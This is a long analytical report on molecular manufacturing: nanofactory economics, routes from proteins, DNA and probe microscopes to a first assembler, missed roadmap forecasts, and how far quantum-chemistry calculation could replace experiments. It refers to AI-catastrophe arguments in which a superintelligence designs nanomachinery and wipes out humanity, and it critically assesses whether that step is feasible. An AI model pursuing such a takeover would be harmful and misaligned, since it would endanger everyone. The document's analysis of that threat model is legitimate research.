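Complexity would mainly affect D, the cost of the first working design. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo repeats Tim May's observation that counting molecules and operations is very different from designing a machine that works correctly through all of its perhaps trillions of physical states. A designer has to rule out the states that would jam or damage the machine, and a complicated product has more of them than a simple one.

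The Foresight Institute, a proponent of molecular manufacturing, expects the cost of even computer chips to fall towards tens of cents per kilogram. But it says product design may become the most significant cost, and hopes that AI will do much of the design work. It is therefore reasonable to claim that complexity would raise the cost of the first copy, even though proponents expect later copies to cost about the same per kilogram whatever the product is.

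The number of copies then becomes very important. Suppose a one-kilogram product costs $1 billion to design and test, and $1 to make.

| Copies sold | Design cost per copy | Total per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,001 |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $1,001 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $2 |

Cutting a product's production cost from $1,000 to $1 would save a huge amount across a billion buyers, but across a thousand buyers the saving could be small next to the cost of developing it. A medical device for a rare disease could therefore stay unaffordable even if its materials cost almost nothing. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made the same point about medicines, where the first pill costs a billion dollars and the second costs 50 cents.

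Molecular manufacturing might also reduce the number of copies sold of each design. Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* (2006), expects general-purpose factories to encourage more variety and faster changes of model, because switching to a new product would be cheap. *Unbounding the Future* argues that people would have no reason to complain if costs stayed high because they kept choosing new products for their benefits. This is fair for clothes and cars, where buyers can keep the old model, but not for a patient with a rare disease who has no older treatment to use.

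Designers could limit the expense by reusing tested parts, as programmers do. Hanson also expects hobbyists to create designs for home factories, as they did programs for personal computers, and people could share these designs for free. He warned in 2003, however, that a single design might cost more than it does today, because a fully automatic process has to work without the factory workers who can notice and fix problems on an assembly line.

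Somebody also has to pay for the design. If a product cost $1 billion to design and anyone could copy it for $1, competition would push its price towards $1 and the designer would never recover the $1 billion. Software and music companies have the same problem, and Hanson expects it to extend to most consumer goods once home factories are cheap enough to stand idle. Companies might sell large bundles, as cable television companies do. A customer could spend most of their income on a "lifestyle package" of rights to make a wide range of clothes, furniture, food and cars, and buy the feedstock separately.

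Sellers would have some freedom to charge much more than production costs. According to *Corporate Cornucopia*, an analysis of commercial molecular manufacturing, a price near the cost of production leaves little money to fund expansion or reward risk, while a high price reduces sales and attracts both legal and illegal competitors.

### Freitas's home nanofactory

Freitas made the most detailed attempt to estimate how molecular manufacturing would affect shop prices. He imagined that over twenty years, nearly every household in a rich country would buy a nanofactory that runs on piped gas and makes a kilogram of goods an hour. He estimated that goods would then cost about $1 per kilogram in 2005 money, or roughly $1.70 today.

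| Item | Cost per kg |
|---|---|
| Feedstock, delivered | $0.70 |
| Purchase of the factory ($4,400 over 44,000 kg) | $0.10 |
| Taxes, fees, design rights and financing | $0.20 |
| Total | $1.00 |

If materials and energy cost nothing, the total would still be $0.30, which Freitas treats as a floor.

The table has no entry for the electricity to run the factory. If the machine wasted 56 MJ per kilogram, propane could supply about half of the energy, provided the factory also used the leftover hydrogen. Buying the rest would cost about 75 cents, bringing the total to $1.75. Freitas's figure of $1 therefore holds only if the machine is fairly efficient.

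Nearly all of the 10 cents for the factory is markup. Freitas says the machine might cost $10 to make and sell for $4,400, with the difference covering advertising, insurance, legal costs, support and profit. The $4,400 price would hold only if home nanofactories could not make more nanofactories. He assumes they would be barred from doing so, partly for safety and partly because investors would not knowingly fund a product that destroyed its own market.

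The 20 cents for taxes, fees and rights is the least reliable number. Freitas lists sixteen kinds of charge, from registration and safety inspections to fees for blocking dangerous products. He estimates several of the largest as a percentage of an assumed total cost of $1 per kilogram, which already includes those charges. A 20 percent tax would add $200 to a product that sold for $1,000 per kilogram.

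Design rights could also cost much more. If a laptop design cost $1 billion and was spread over ten million two-kilogram laptops, it would add $50 per kilogram. Freitas accepts that licence fees could push some luxury or specialised items well above $1 per kilogram. His estimate is more convincing for socks and chairs, whose designs are simple or freely available, than for computers.

He then estimated the effect on the whole economy. In 2005, Americans spent 12.8 percent of their consumer budget on durable goods, such as cars and appliances, 29 percent on nondurables, such as food, and 58.2 percent on services. Freitas assumed that durables would become 100 times cheaper and nondurables five times cheaper over the twenty years, while the price of services kept rising by 4 percent a year. Services would then make up 95.5 percent of spending and durable goods only 0.1 percent.

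The general price level would still rise, because services make up most of the budget, but inflation would slow from 4 percent to 1.4 percent a year. Only a very fast change would produce severe deflation, about 33.5 percent if every household got a nanofactory within one year. Freitas thought governments could offset even that by creating money. He was more worried about jobs, since about 40 percent of employees in rich countries worked in manufacturing, farming or trade.

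Freitas's calculation assumes that people would keep buying the same quantity of goods. A footnote in the paper gives the futurist Ray Kurzweil's reason to doubt this. The price of a given amount of computing had been halving about every year, but people bought so much more of it that the electronics industry grew by 18 percent a year for fifty years. If people responded to cheap goods in the same way, goods would make up a larger share of spending than Freitas calculated.

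### How much of the economy is at stake

Hanson (2000) had earlier made a much smaller estimate in a mailing-list message. Manufacturing was about 17 percent of the US economy, and owners of physical capital such as machines and buildings received about 20 percent of all income. Multiplying the two gives about 3.5 percent for the physical capital used in manufacturing, so making all of it free would be worth about one year of ordinary economic growth.

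He put the point differently in 2003, writing that manufacturing accounted for only about 15 percent of the cost of most consumer goods, and that physical capital made up about a third of that. For a $100 pair of shoes, manufacturing would be $15, including $5 for the machines, so the shoes would still cost $95 if the machines were free.

Freitas's price cuts imply that people buying the same goods as in 2005 would save about 36 percent of their spending, ten times Hanson's 3.5 percent. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but most of the gap comes from what each author assumes would become cheap. Hanson assumes that only the machines become free, while Freitas cuts the whole shop price, which includes factory wages, transport, retailing, design and brand names.

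John Clark, replying to Hanson on the mailing list, argued that 17 percent was far too low because nanotechnology would also replace farming, most transport, construction and many services. Nobody would need a plumber or mechanic, he argued, if it was easier to make a new part. Hanson answered that Clark was imagining a machine that could do almost anything, including cooking meals and giving haircuts. Hanson used "nanotech" to mean only very precise factories, which people would still have to learn to use.

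Hanson's estimate of the savings seems too low for a fully automatic home factory, which would save on labour, shipping and shops as well as machines. But much of the extra saving would come from automation and local production. In his 2006 scenarios, Hanson treats these as separate assumptions from atomic precision and suggests that mature 3D printing could provide them. A less precise home factory would therefore bring some of the same savings, so they shouldn't all be attributed to molecular manufacturing.

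Phoenix (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, replied to Hanson's doubts from the same year. He said that a new technology can change the speed of progress, as when computers took off only after transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects manufacturing to improve only gradually, but it doesn't address Hanson's question about how much of a product's price comes from manufacturing.

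### What would stay scarce

The Kurzweil Library's *The (needed) new economics of abundance* argues that people have no experience of widespread abundance and need a new economics for it. Hanson considers ordinary economics sufficient. In *The Singularity and Nanotechnology* (Hanson 1996), he objected to the phrase "effectively zero price" because all prices are relative, and asked people to specify which price would become much smaller than which other. If manufactured goods became cheap, anything that factories couldn't make would become expensive by comparison.

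Rare elements would stay scarce, because a nanofactory rearranges atoms but can't turn one element into another. The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space* emphasises that a nanofactory could often use common elements such as carbon and oxygen in place of rarer ones. Carbon could replace many metals used for strength or electrical conduction, but not the uranium in a reactor or the phosphorus in food, because those uses depend on the element itself.

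Energy would also cost something, though perhaps less than now. Nanofactories could make cheap solar panels, which would power more nanofactories. Drexler expected solar film to cost less than $0.10 per square metre. Freitas calculated that diamond panels on cheap rural land could generate electricity for about $0.001 per kWh, a hundredth of the usual price, excluding storage and transmission.

But Freitas doubted that consumers would get most of the saving. Landowners could sell the electricity at the going rate, so buyers would bid up the price of the land until most of the profit went to its owners. Tariffs and environmental rules could have a similar effect on the price. The Foresight Institute overlooks this when it forecasts that energy costs will no longer limit economic growth.

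All the energy that people use eventually becomes heat. Freitas's household factory makes about 4,400 kg of goods a year. If two billion households each had one, and each kilogram released 56 MJ, the factories would give off about 16 terawatts. That would be a large increase on the roughly 20 terawatts humanity now uses in total, but it would equal only about a hundredth of a percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

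Heat would become a serious limit if there were much more machinery. Reason reported that attendees at a nanotechnology conference were told that 100 billion people could live sustainably at an American standard, and that heat pollution seemed to be the ultimate limit to growth. Freitas suggests a limit of about 10 kg of active nanomachinery per person. Even that could be far too much if the machines ran at full power. Freitas elsewhere gave a figure of one megawatt per kilogram for working arms. At that rate, 10 kg for each of eight billion people would release about half as much heat as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. His limit makes sense only if most of the machinery is idle or runs much cooler.

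Land matters more to most households than elements or heat. Freitas notes that ordinary houses cost only about $1 per kilogram to build, so nanofactories would have little price advantage unless houses became much lighter. If they did, people would probably spend the savings on bigger houses or bidding up land in desirable places. A house in the centre of a popular city could therefore become more expensive to buy even if it became cheaper to build.

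Human time and attention would also stay scarce. Customers would still have to learn which products exist, whether they work and how to use them, which Hanson counts as part of the cost of marketing. Freitas expects restaurants to survive because diners pay for service and atmosphere as well as food. Services would become much cheaper only if AI robots replaced the people who provide them, and Freitas is unsure how far customers would accept that.

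Legal permission could be deliberately kept scarce. A patent holder can refuse to license a product, and a government can ban home factories from making certain things or copying themselves. *Unbounding the Future* does not estimate the cost of regulation and insurance because both depend on people's choices and could rise or fall regardless of the engineering.

Finally, people value some goods partly because others can't have them. Pearls cost $27,000 per kilogram in Freitas's list although their atoms are common. A nanofactory might make perfect pearls for a dollar, but they would no longer be a sign of wealth, just as aluminium tableware stopped being a luxury when the metal became cheap. Buyers who wanted to show their rank would instead buy something a factory couldn't copy, such as an original painting.

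Hanson and Drexler argued about this in 2013. Hanson said Drexler expected most people to feel that they had "enough" and so to see little reason for conflict. He wrote that most economists gave up that idea long ago. He argued that people with less access to energy, raw materials and good designs would still be poor by comparison, and would work hard to catch up.

In a reply that Hanson published on Overcoming Bias, Drexler denied making any such claim. He said he knew that people compete over rank, but his argument was about nations, which would have no vital interest in fighting over resources that were no longer scarce or important. Hanson accepted the correction but found it hard to imagine nations losing interest in resources while their citizens still cared greatly about having more.

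Drexler's narrower claim is plausible for oil or metal ores that carbon and sunlight could replace. It would not apply to land, and nations might come to fight over access to the best designs.

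## Routes from present laboratory tools to the first molecular factory

Cheap goods would depend on one nanofactory making the next, but something else has to make the first. No existing tool can build the programmable arm described in *Nanosystems*, though one such arm could perhaps build another. The arm contains about four million atoms, while the largest pattern anyone has built by mechanically placing carbon contains 18.

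The usual answer to this bootstrapping problem is to build tools in generations, as toolmakers did when they used crude lathes to make better ones. Each generation of molecular tools has to be simple enough for the previous one to make and good enough to make the next. If one generation can't be made, the sequence stops there, even if the final factory is physically possible.

*Productive Nanosystems*, a 2007 technology roadmap from Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute, estimated what laboratories could already make with atomic precision. The table gives its rough figures for three possible starting points, along with the main step each still lacks.

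| Starting point | Atoms in a typical product | Copies per run | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning probe microscopes | 100 | 1 | Reliable placement over long sequences, with many more reactions |
| Designed proteins | 1,000 | 10²⁰ | Machines that build in stiffer materials |
| DNA structures | 1 million | 10¹¹ | Finer positioning, and control over reactions |

### The ribosome

The ribosome, the protein-making machine that Drexler took as his model in *Engines of Creation*, contains more than 100,000 atoms. Its instructions come on a strand of messenger RNA copied from a gene. Each group of three letters stands for one of about twenty amino acids. Small carrier molecules bring the amino acids, and a carrier stays in place only if its three letters match the next three on the strand. The ribosome then joins the amino acid to a growing chain and moves along. The finished chain folds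 into a shape that determines what the protein does.

Cells prove that molecular machines can follow instructions to build precise structures in enormous numbers, and they also copy the machinery itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, give algae as an example in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some algae are solar-powered factories a micrometre wide, and their populations can double in less than a day.

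But a nanofactory would need abilities that the ribosome doesn't have. The ribosome adds each amino acid to the end of a chain, so it never has to reach a chosen site on a solid. It needs no stiff arm, because the molecules that carry amino acids to it drift in at random and the wrong ones fall away. The chain then folds into a protein largely because its oily parts cluster away from the surrounding water. A machine in a vacuum would have to replace both the random delivery and the folding.

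The ribosome is also much less accurate than a nanofactory would have to be. It makes roughly one mistake in every few thousand amino acids, whereas Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate only one in 10⁸ operations. Cells copy DNA with only about one lasting error per billion letters because they check the copy and repair mistakes, but Phoenix's factory would leave most of its placements unchecked.

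Ribosomes can make hard materials indirectly, through the proteins they build. In bone, proteins form a scaffold that guides the growth of mineral crystals. In wood, enzymes make small molecules that link up into lignin, a tough polymer. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as the way to start. Ribosomes would make proteins, the proteins would handle other materials, and the resulting tools would build smaller, more precise tools. They think it is "almost certainly possible" for a genome to produce tiny devices that manipulate individual atoms.

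Bone is good evidence that soft machinery can shape a hard material. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the plan, because cells don't control where each atom of the mineral goes.

### Why life is soft

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if proteins could build such tools, no organism has them because evolution is a poor designer. Even a mutation that raises reproduction by 3 percent, a large advantage, has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population rather than dying out. Changes that help only in combination are much harder to find. If five genes each occur in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five.

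Evolution keeps modifying old designs. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up, a detour of about fifteen feet, because giraffes inherited its route from fish. A molecular arm would be useless until it was complete, so evolution might never produce one even if an engineer would find it simple.

They make a similar argument about materials. Strong bonds link the amino acids along a protein chain, but forces ten to several hundred times weaker hold the folded chain in shape. A small mutation in such a loose structure often produces a slightly different protein that still works, so natural selection has many variants to act on. A rigid, densely bonded structure would offer fewer. Hair and wood contain additional strong bonds, which suggests that carbon chemistry allows tougher bodies than evolution usually produces.

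Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines*, is much more impressed by evolution. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a version of Open Philanthropy's 2015 review with interview notes, quotes him as saying that he would be very surprised if engineers could make a form of life that works better than the existing one. He thinks rigid machines might, at most, work in a narrow range of conditions. If they needed a vacuum and very low temperatures, he says, they would have almost no economic importance.

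Weak bonds do something that strong ones can't. A rough estimate of how long an attachment of energy E survives is

lifetime ≈ 10⁻¹³ seconds × e^(E/kT)

At room temperature, an attachment of 0.5 eV lasts about 25 microseconds, and one of 1 eV lasts nearly two hours. A carbon–carbon bond, at 3.6 eV, effectively never breaks. Parts that drift together in a liquid often meet in the wrong orientation, and weak bonds let them separate and meet again. Enzymes also need weak bonds to release their products.

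Yudkowsky and Soares are right that chemistry permits much stronger materials than protein, since people already manufacture diamond. But evolution's limits only partly explain why proteins are soft. An engineer who replaced their weak bonds with strong ones would also need machinery to deliver parts, correct mistakes and release products. Such machinery may be possible in a vacuum, where Drexler's machines would work, but evolution's shortcomings don't show that engineers could get from protein to those machines through a series of intermediate machines that can each be built.

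### What AI can design

The 2007 roadmap described protein design as a search through a huge number of sequences. AI has made this search far easier. One program can now propose the shape and amino-acid sequence of a new protein meant to bind to a chosen target. A second program then predicts how the sequence would fold and attach to the target.

The published success rates often measure only whether the two programs agree. In *CODesign* (2026), for example, a design passes if the predicted binder matches the intended shape to within 0.15 nm, the predictor's confidence is high, and its estimated error in how the two proteins fit together is below 0.7 nm. That error limit is almost three times the distance between neighbouring sites on diamond.

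Many designs fail even these tests. *From Surfaces to Volumes* (2026) reports a pass rate of 19.9 percent for its method on one difficult set of targets, compared with about 15 percent for an earlier program. On another benchmark, where a shape passes if any one of eight sequences works, it reports a pass rate of 32 percent. None of these percentages comes from laboratory measurements.

*SeedProteo* (2025), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, reports better laboratory results, with hit rates of 70 to 80 percent against two proteins of medical interest and some designs binding at picomolar strength. These are the developer's own figures, and results on two targets are weak evidence of how the method would do on harder ones. Even a very strong binder, at one picomolar, holds its target with only about 0.7 eV, a fifth of the energy of a single carbon–carbon bond.

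A designed binder is still very far from a device that places atoms. It sticks to a target that drifts past, which takes no moving parts or instructions. An enzyme is somewhat closer because it holds molecules in position while a bond forms or breaks, but it acts on any suitable molecule that enters its pocket, then lets the product drift away. Success at designing binders doesn't test any of the abilities a placing device would need, which are to carry its reactive site to a chosen spot on a solid, react only there, and then reload.

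Combining many proteins into a larger machine is a separate problem. Jayapurna, in *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis*, the plan for a British research programme, says AI has effectively solved the problem of predicting how a protein folds. But engineers still can't program proteins to organise themselves into large structures with several functions. The parts tend to settle into wrong arrangements that are almost as stable as the right one. Cells avoid this by using energy to reject mistakes, but designers haven't yet reproduced that on a large scale.

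### DNA frameworks and molecular arms

DNA is easier to design with than protein because its letters pair in a simple, predictable way. In DNA origami, a few hundred short strands fold a long strand into a planned shape by each pinning two or more parts of it together. Every short strand ends up in a known position, so a designer can use it to attach a protein or particle there.

The roadmap proposed using DNA as the frame of a molecular machine, proteins as precise connectors, and other materials for the working parts. It said a well-equipped laboratory could already design and make a new DNA structure of a familiar type in about a day. The DNA cost at least a dollar per milligram, or a million dollars per kilogram, though this would matter little for the first few machines.

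Some DNA structures move. In 2018, Friedrich Simmel's group at the Technical University of Munich described a DNA arm 25 nm long on a flat DNA base. An electric field swings the arm between chosen positions within milliseconds, so a computer can control it. But the positions are nanometres apart, and the arm carries its load without controlling a chemical reaction.

Chemists have built smaller machines that do control reactions. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecular ring that slides along an axle, collects amino acids from it and joins them in order. The ring resembles a ribosome, but chemists had to attach the amino acids to the axle beforehand, so each new sequence needs a new axle. In 2017, the group reported a machine whose arm moves a molecule between two or more reactive sites. The order of the moves determines which of four versions of the product it makes.

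Leigh's machines show that mechanical motion can direct chemistry in a liquid. The Munich arm shows that an outside signal can move a molecular device quickly. A first-generation molecular factory would need to combine both abilities in one machine and repeat the process thousands of times on one growing object.

### From soft machines to hard ones

Drexler prefers the biological route. According to the GiveWell notes, he imagines something like a 3D printer that assembles itself from biological molecules and works in liquid. Tiny light-controlled stepper motors would move its head along three axes, about a nanometre at a time. The head would prepare sites for building blocks to attach, much like the moving catalyst in his 2015 workshop talk.

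Later machines would have to be much stiffer to place atoms on diamond. For a fixed safety margin, the stiffness an arm needs rises with the inverse square of the distance between sites. Drexler's 2015 design needs about 0.25 N/m for sites 1 nm apart, so sites 0.25 nm apart would need sixteen times as much, or 4 N/m.

Protein is about as stiff as epoxy resin. A protein rod 20 nm long would reach a stiffness of 0.25 N/m if it were about 8 nm thick, which seems practical. To reach 4 N/m, it would have to be about 16 nm thick, nearly as thick as it is long. Protein arms could therefore plausibly place nanometre-sized blocks but would struggle to place atoms on diamond. At least one intermediate generation of machines would have to use smaller blocks and stiffer materials.

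Drexler would keep the machines in liquid for as long as possible, because liquid delivers molecules and turns them in every direction without any machinery. The next machines might control a molecule's position but still rely on random motion to turn it the right way round. Later machines would do more of this themselves until they no longer needed the liquid. According to GiveWell, he has not written much about the change from liquid to dry machines.

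Jones agrees with Drexler that biology is the better starting point, but thinks it "completely unclear" how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones. He also says he can't rule it out on specific technical grounds. His view fits the evidence, since the first soft machines look buildable and hard machines may be possible, but nobody has demonstrated the generation of machines that would connect them.

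### Starting from a microscope

The direct route avoids that transition by working on solids in a vacuum from the beginning. Philip Moriarty, who led the attempt to place carbon on diamond, told Open Philanthropy that he was most enthusiastic about this approach. It already has the precision that the biological route lacks, but it is slow and unreliable, and few reactions are known.

The first device might be smaller than the arm in *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a later design for a molecular manipulator with 2,596 atoms. At two atoms per placement, it would take about 1,300 placements, or less than a day at one a minute. For even odds of a perfect result without corrections, the failure rate per placement could be no higher than about 1 in 1,900. That is roughly 130 times lower than the 7 percent at CBN Nano Technologies, but far easier to achieve than the 1 in 60 million needed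 for a complete assembler.

Speed therefore isn't the main obstacle to a very small first device. A three-dimensional machine with moving parts would need many more reactions than the company has demonstrated. It might also need temporary supports, since a half-built machine could bend or react with itself.

Speed matters more for a full-sized arm. An arm of ten million atoms would take five million placements, or nine and a half years at one a minute. Ten building sites, or a tenfold increase in speed, would cut this to about a year. To place its own mass in a day, the finished arm would have to make about 60 placements a second. The Battelle roadmap describes this as realistic because a mechanism 100 nm across should be able to move thousands to millions of times a second.

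Microscopes could never make bulk goods themselves. A million tips, each placing two carbon atoms every second for a year, would produce only about 1.3 billionths of a gram. The roadmap describes their output as inherently low and proposes using them to make sensors, quantum devices and components of the first molecular machines. It proposes running many tips together on small positioning devices made with chip-industry methods. The tips would need to have identical structures and detect when they have picked up or released a load. The molecular tools of 2025 and 2026 largely meet the requirement for identical structures, but not yet the one for built-in sensing.

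### Forecasts from 2007 and 2015

The roadmap also forecast when each level of capability might arrive. Counting from 2007, its ranges give the following dates.

| Level | What laboratories could make | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Next generation | Layered crystals, using many tips; self-assembled structures of about 10 million atoms | 2009–2017 |
| Level 1 | Varied 3D structures, using many tips; tough polymer structures from artificial ribosome-like machines | 2012–2022 |
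| Level 2 | Solid systems in many materials, built by molecular machines | 2017–2032 |
| Level 3 | Systems as complex as ordinary products of 2007 | 2022–2037 |

The final level, with products weighing a kilogram, has the same starting date but no firm end date. The dates for Level 1 have passed, and nobody has made anything close to its products. The leading microscope in 2026 builds at only one site, and artificial ribosome-like machines make only very short chains.

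This delay is only weak evidence that the later levels are impossible, because the coordinated programme the roadmap called for never happened. The roadmap also warned that nobody could say much about development times or costs without concrete designs. Its date ranges are therefore best treated as informed guesses by people who wanted the work to happen.

The people Open Philanthropy interviewed for its 2015 review generally thought some form of molecular manufacturing was plausible. They disagreed more about timing. Drexler said it would be hard to rule out success within ten years of starting a well-funded, well-organised programme. Moriarty, speaking in 2014, thought that building even small three-dimensional objects atom by atom might optimistically take about 30 years, and that advanced manufacturing would come later.

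These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Drexler was describing a large programme that did not exist, while Moriarty was judging a small field that had advanced slowly. Drexler blamed the slow progress on a lack of agreement about feasibility and the best route, whereas Jones thought the science was hard. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

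The interviewees mostly expected that anyone watching closely would see dangerous capabilities coming, unless a government developed them in secret. Phoenix thought a secret project might succeed in as little as ten years, since it could hire capable scientists who were not famous enough for anyone to notice their absence. Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought that unusual chemical shipments, funding and staffing would reveal such a project.

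CBN Nano Technologies was silent for a long time before publishing its first papers, which gives Phoenix's view some support, although the company's results were far from a dangerous capability.

### Work that governments and others now fund

In a newer programme relevant to the biological route, the research organisation Speculative Technologies is developing a way to build structures from modular blocks made of proteins and other materials. This is close to Drexler's first step. The organisation says that people can currently build structures from several different proteins mostly by making small changes to structures that evolved.

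The larger programme, Britain's ARIA *Universal Fabricators*, has £50 million and funds 11 teams working to guide the assembly of minerals and composite materials with proteins. Four teams are working on hollow optical fibres, three on membranes that could purify lithium, and four on magnets without rare-earth elements. The programme runs until August 2029.

These teams are testing whether designed proteins can control the structure of a hard material, an ability that any route from soft machines to hard ones would require. They are not trying to place individual atoms. Jayapurna's preliminary targets are boundaries between protein and mineral that are smooth to within 10 nm, or ideally 1 nm, and at least a gram or ten metres of material a month. Even the 1 nm target is four times the spacing between neighbouring sites on diamond.

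## What a superintelligence could design by calculation alone

All the known routes to a first nanofactory involve years of laboratory trial and error. The fifth step of the argument is that a superintelligence could avoid most of this work by reasoning and simulation, with only a few experiments to confirm the result. Some accounts of AI catastrophe go further and assume the design would work on the first attempt.

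The idea of designing by calculation alone has some basis, because physicists have known the equations that govern chemical bonds since the 1920s. But the equations are very hard to solve accurately for more than a few atoms, and a solution is useful only if the designer knows what is actually on the surface.

### Designing with room for error

Drexler's exploratory engineering avoids much of this difficulty. The designer tries to show that a machine would work even if the estimates were badly wrong, rather than predict exactly how it will behave. For example, if a material might be only half as stiff as calculated, the designer can compensate by making a rod 19 percent thicker, because a rod's bending stiffness grows with the fourth power of its thickness.

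Reactions can have margins too. At room temperature, an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ requires an energy margin of about 0.9 eV between the right outcome and the wrong one. A designer who suspects the calculation is off by 0.2 eV can look for a reaction with a calculated margin of 1.1 eV.

A machine is also more likely to be feasible if there are several ways to build each part. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats an example of Drexler's in which a machine needs five subsystems, including a motor, a vacuum pump and a gas-tight wall, and engineers can think of ten plausible ways to make each. Suppose every option has an even chance of working. A design that uses one option for each subsystem has only a 1 in 32 chance of working. But all ten options for a subsystem would fail only once in 1,024 cases, so the chance that at least one working combination exists is 99.5 percent. A flaw in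 one published motor is therefore weak evidence that the machine is impossible.

The 99.5 percent figure holds only if the options fail independently. If all ten motors needed the same unproven reaction, they could all fail together. Smalley raised objections of this kind, arguing that hardly any reactions would work under mechanical control.

Exploratory engineering has had some successes. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel with liquid fuels but not with gunpowder. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals almost everywhere, about 19 years before it happened. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples,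 and says the method looks better for showing that a plausible path exists than for predicting when anyone will complete it.

### Why a possible machine may not be buildable

The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation. His equation showed which fuels could work, but engineers had to test engines, which often failed, to learn how to build a pump and keep an engine from melting.

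Drexler's example of the five subsystems shows the same gap. An engineer can be almost certain that one of the 100,000 possible combinations works without knowing which. Testing each part separately would take about two attempts per subsystem, or ten in all. Testing only complete machines would take about 30 attempts. Without any tests, the engineer would have to pick a working option for all five subsystems by calculation.

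Longer sequences are much more likely to fail. Phoenix's plan for growing a factory from a single fabricator has about 60 devices. If calculation got each device right 99 percent of the time, and nobody tested any along the way, the whole sequence would succeed 55 percent of the time. At 90 percent per device, it would succeed about once in 550 attempts.

Designers can also leave the widest margins in machines that nobody has to build yet. They can make a future arm as thick as necessary and assume that some earlier machine will supply the parts. But the first tools have to come from molecules that chemists can make today, and the best available reaction may have a very small margin. Drexler's method therefore supports the claim that some machines are possible well, but the early steps towards them require much more exact predictions.

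### What it takes to calculate a reaction

Electrons hold atoms together, so predicting a reaction means calculating how the electrons will rearrange. Every electron repels every other, so the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of electrons, and chemists use approximations instead.

The most common method is density functional theory (DFT), which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of following each one. The amount of computation grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. *Coupled Cluster con MōLe* (2026) says DFT is often not accurate enough for quantitative predictions. A more accurate method, coupled-cluster theory, accounts for the way electrons avoid one another in pairs and larger groups. Many chemists regard a version called CCSD(T) as the gold standard. Its results are typically within about 0.04 eV of experiment,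 but the computation grows as the seventh power of the system's size.

Suppose, to keep the comparison simple, that a calculation on 20 atoms takes an hour with either method.

| Number of atoms | DFT (cube) | CCSD(T) (seventh power) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 40 | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 100 | 5 days | 9 years |
| 200 | 6 weeks | 1,100 years |
| 2,000 | 114 years | 11 billion years |

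With a thousand times more computing power, DFT could handle only ten times as many atoms in the same time, and CCSD(T) only 2.7 times as many.

Small errors in calculated energy barriers matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on the barriers. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 eV changes a predicted rate nearly fiftyfold, and an error of 0.04 eV changes it about fivefold. *Reactive Chemistry at Unrestricted Coupled Cluster Level* (2025) reports that DFT frequently fails for reactions, where bonds are partly broken. It also reports that a model trained on coupled-cluster results predicted energy barriers more accurately than one trained on DFT results, by over 0.1 eV.

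One calculation gives the energy for only one arrangement of the atoms. To follow a reaction, a simulation has to recalculate the forces for about every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) of the reaction. Simulating a tool held against a site for a tenth of a microsecond would take 100 million steps. At one minute per step, this would take 190 years.

No one could find a failure rate of one in 10¹⁵ by simulating the same placement until it failed. The designer has to calculate the energy margin instead and put it into the formula for competing reactions, so the margin's accuracy matters even more.

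### Ways around the cost

The seventh-power growth in computation can be avoided, because electrons far apart barely affect each other. Chemists have used this to develop local versions of coupled-cluster theory, in which the computation can grow almost in proportion to the size of the molecule, with some loss of accuracy.

Designers can also use the slower method only for the atoms that react. When Cowie and colleagues simulated placing carbon on silicon, they used DFT for the atoms at the reaction site and a much faster approximation for their surroundings.

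The largest recent change is in learned models of atomic forces. These AI systems train on many quantum calculations, then estimate the forces on new arrangements of atoms without new ones. In *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) released more than 140 million DFT calculations to train such models. The calculations cover 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms, including some in the middle of reactions, and took billions of hours of processor time. *UMA* (2025) describes a family of general-purpose models trained partly on 75 million of these calculations.

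Most of the computing time for the quantum calculations is spent at the beginning. After training, the time a model needs for each new estimate is roughly proportional to the number of atoms. If a model took a hundredth of a second per step, the simulation that needed 190 years would take 12 days.

A model trained on DFT results also reproduces DFT's errors, so researchers have begun training on coupled-cluster results. The 2025 work on reactive chemistry calculated energies and forces for 3,119 arrangements of organic molecules. *Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy for systems with extended covalent networks* (2025) claims coupled-cluster accuracy for solids bonded in continuous networks. These solids include diamond, so the result is directly relevant to molecular manufacturing if it holds up.

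But the reactive coupled-cluster dataset is about 45,000 times smaller than the DFT one, and it covers molecules reacting in a gas, which is very different from a tool pressing against a half-finished surface with bonds stretched almost to breaking. A designer of new molecular machines would need learned models for arrangements unlike anything in their training data, where such models are least reliable.

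Learned models therefore seem to have weakened the objection that such simulations take too much computing, but not the objection that nobody knows when to trust them. An AI could check a model by running the compute-intensive method on small clusters of atoms cut from the larger system. That would catch many errors without experiments but miss effects that depend on the wider surface.

### Predictions and results

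Mechanosynthesis offers only a few cases for comparing calculations with experiments.

| Case | Calculation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Germanium tool placing carbon on diamond | Failed in four of five runs (2004), succeeded every time (2006) | None |
| Germanium tool on hydrogen-capped silicon | Competing bonds nearly equal, at 5.200 and 5.139 eV | Left its carbon in 184 of 197 trials |
| Germanium tool on bare silicon | Competing bonds nearly equal, at 5.213 and 5.184 eV | Left its carbon in 107 of 197 trials |
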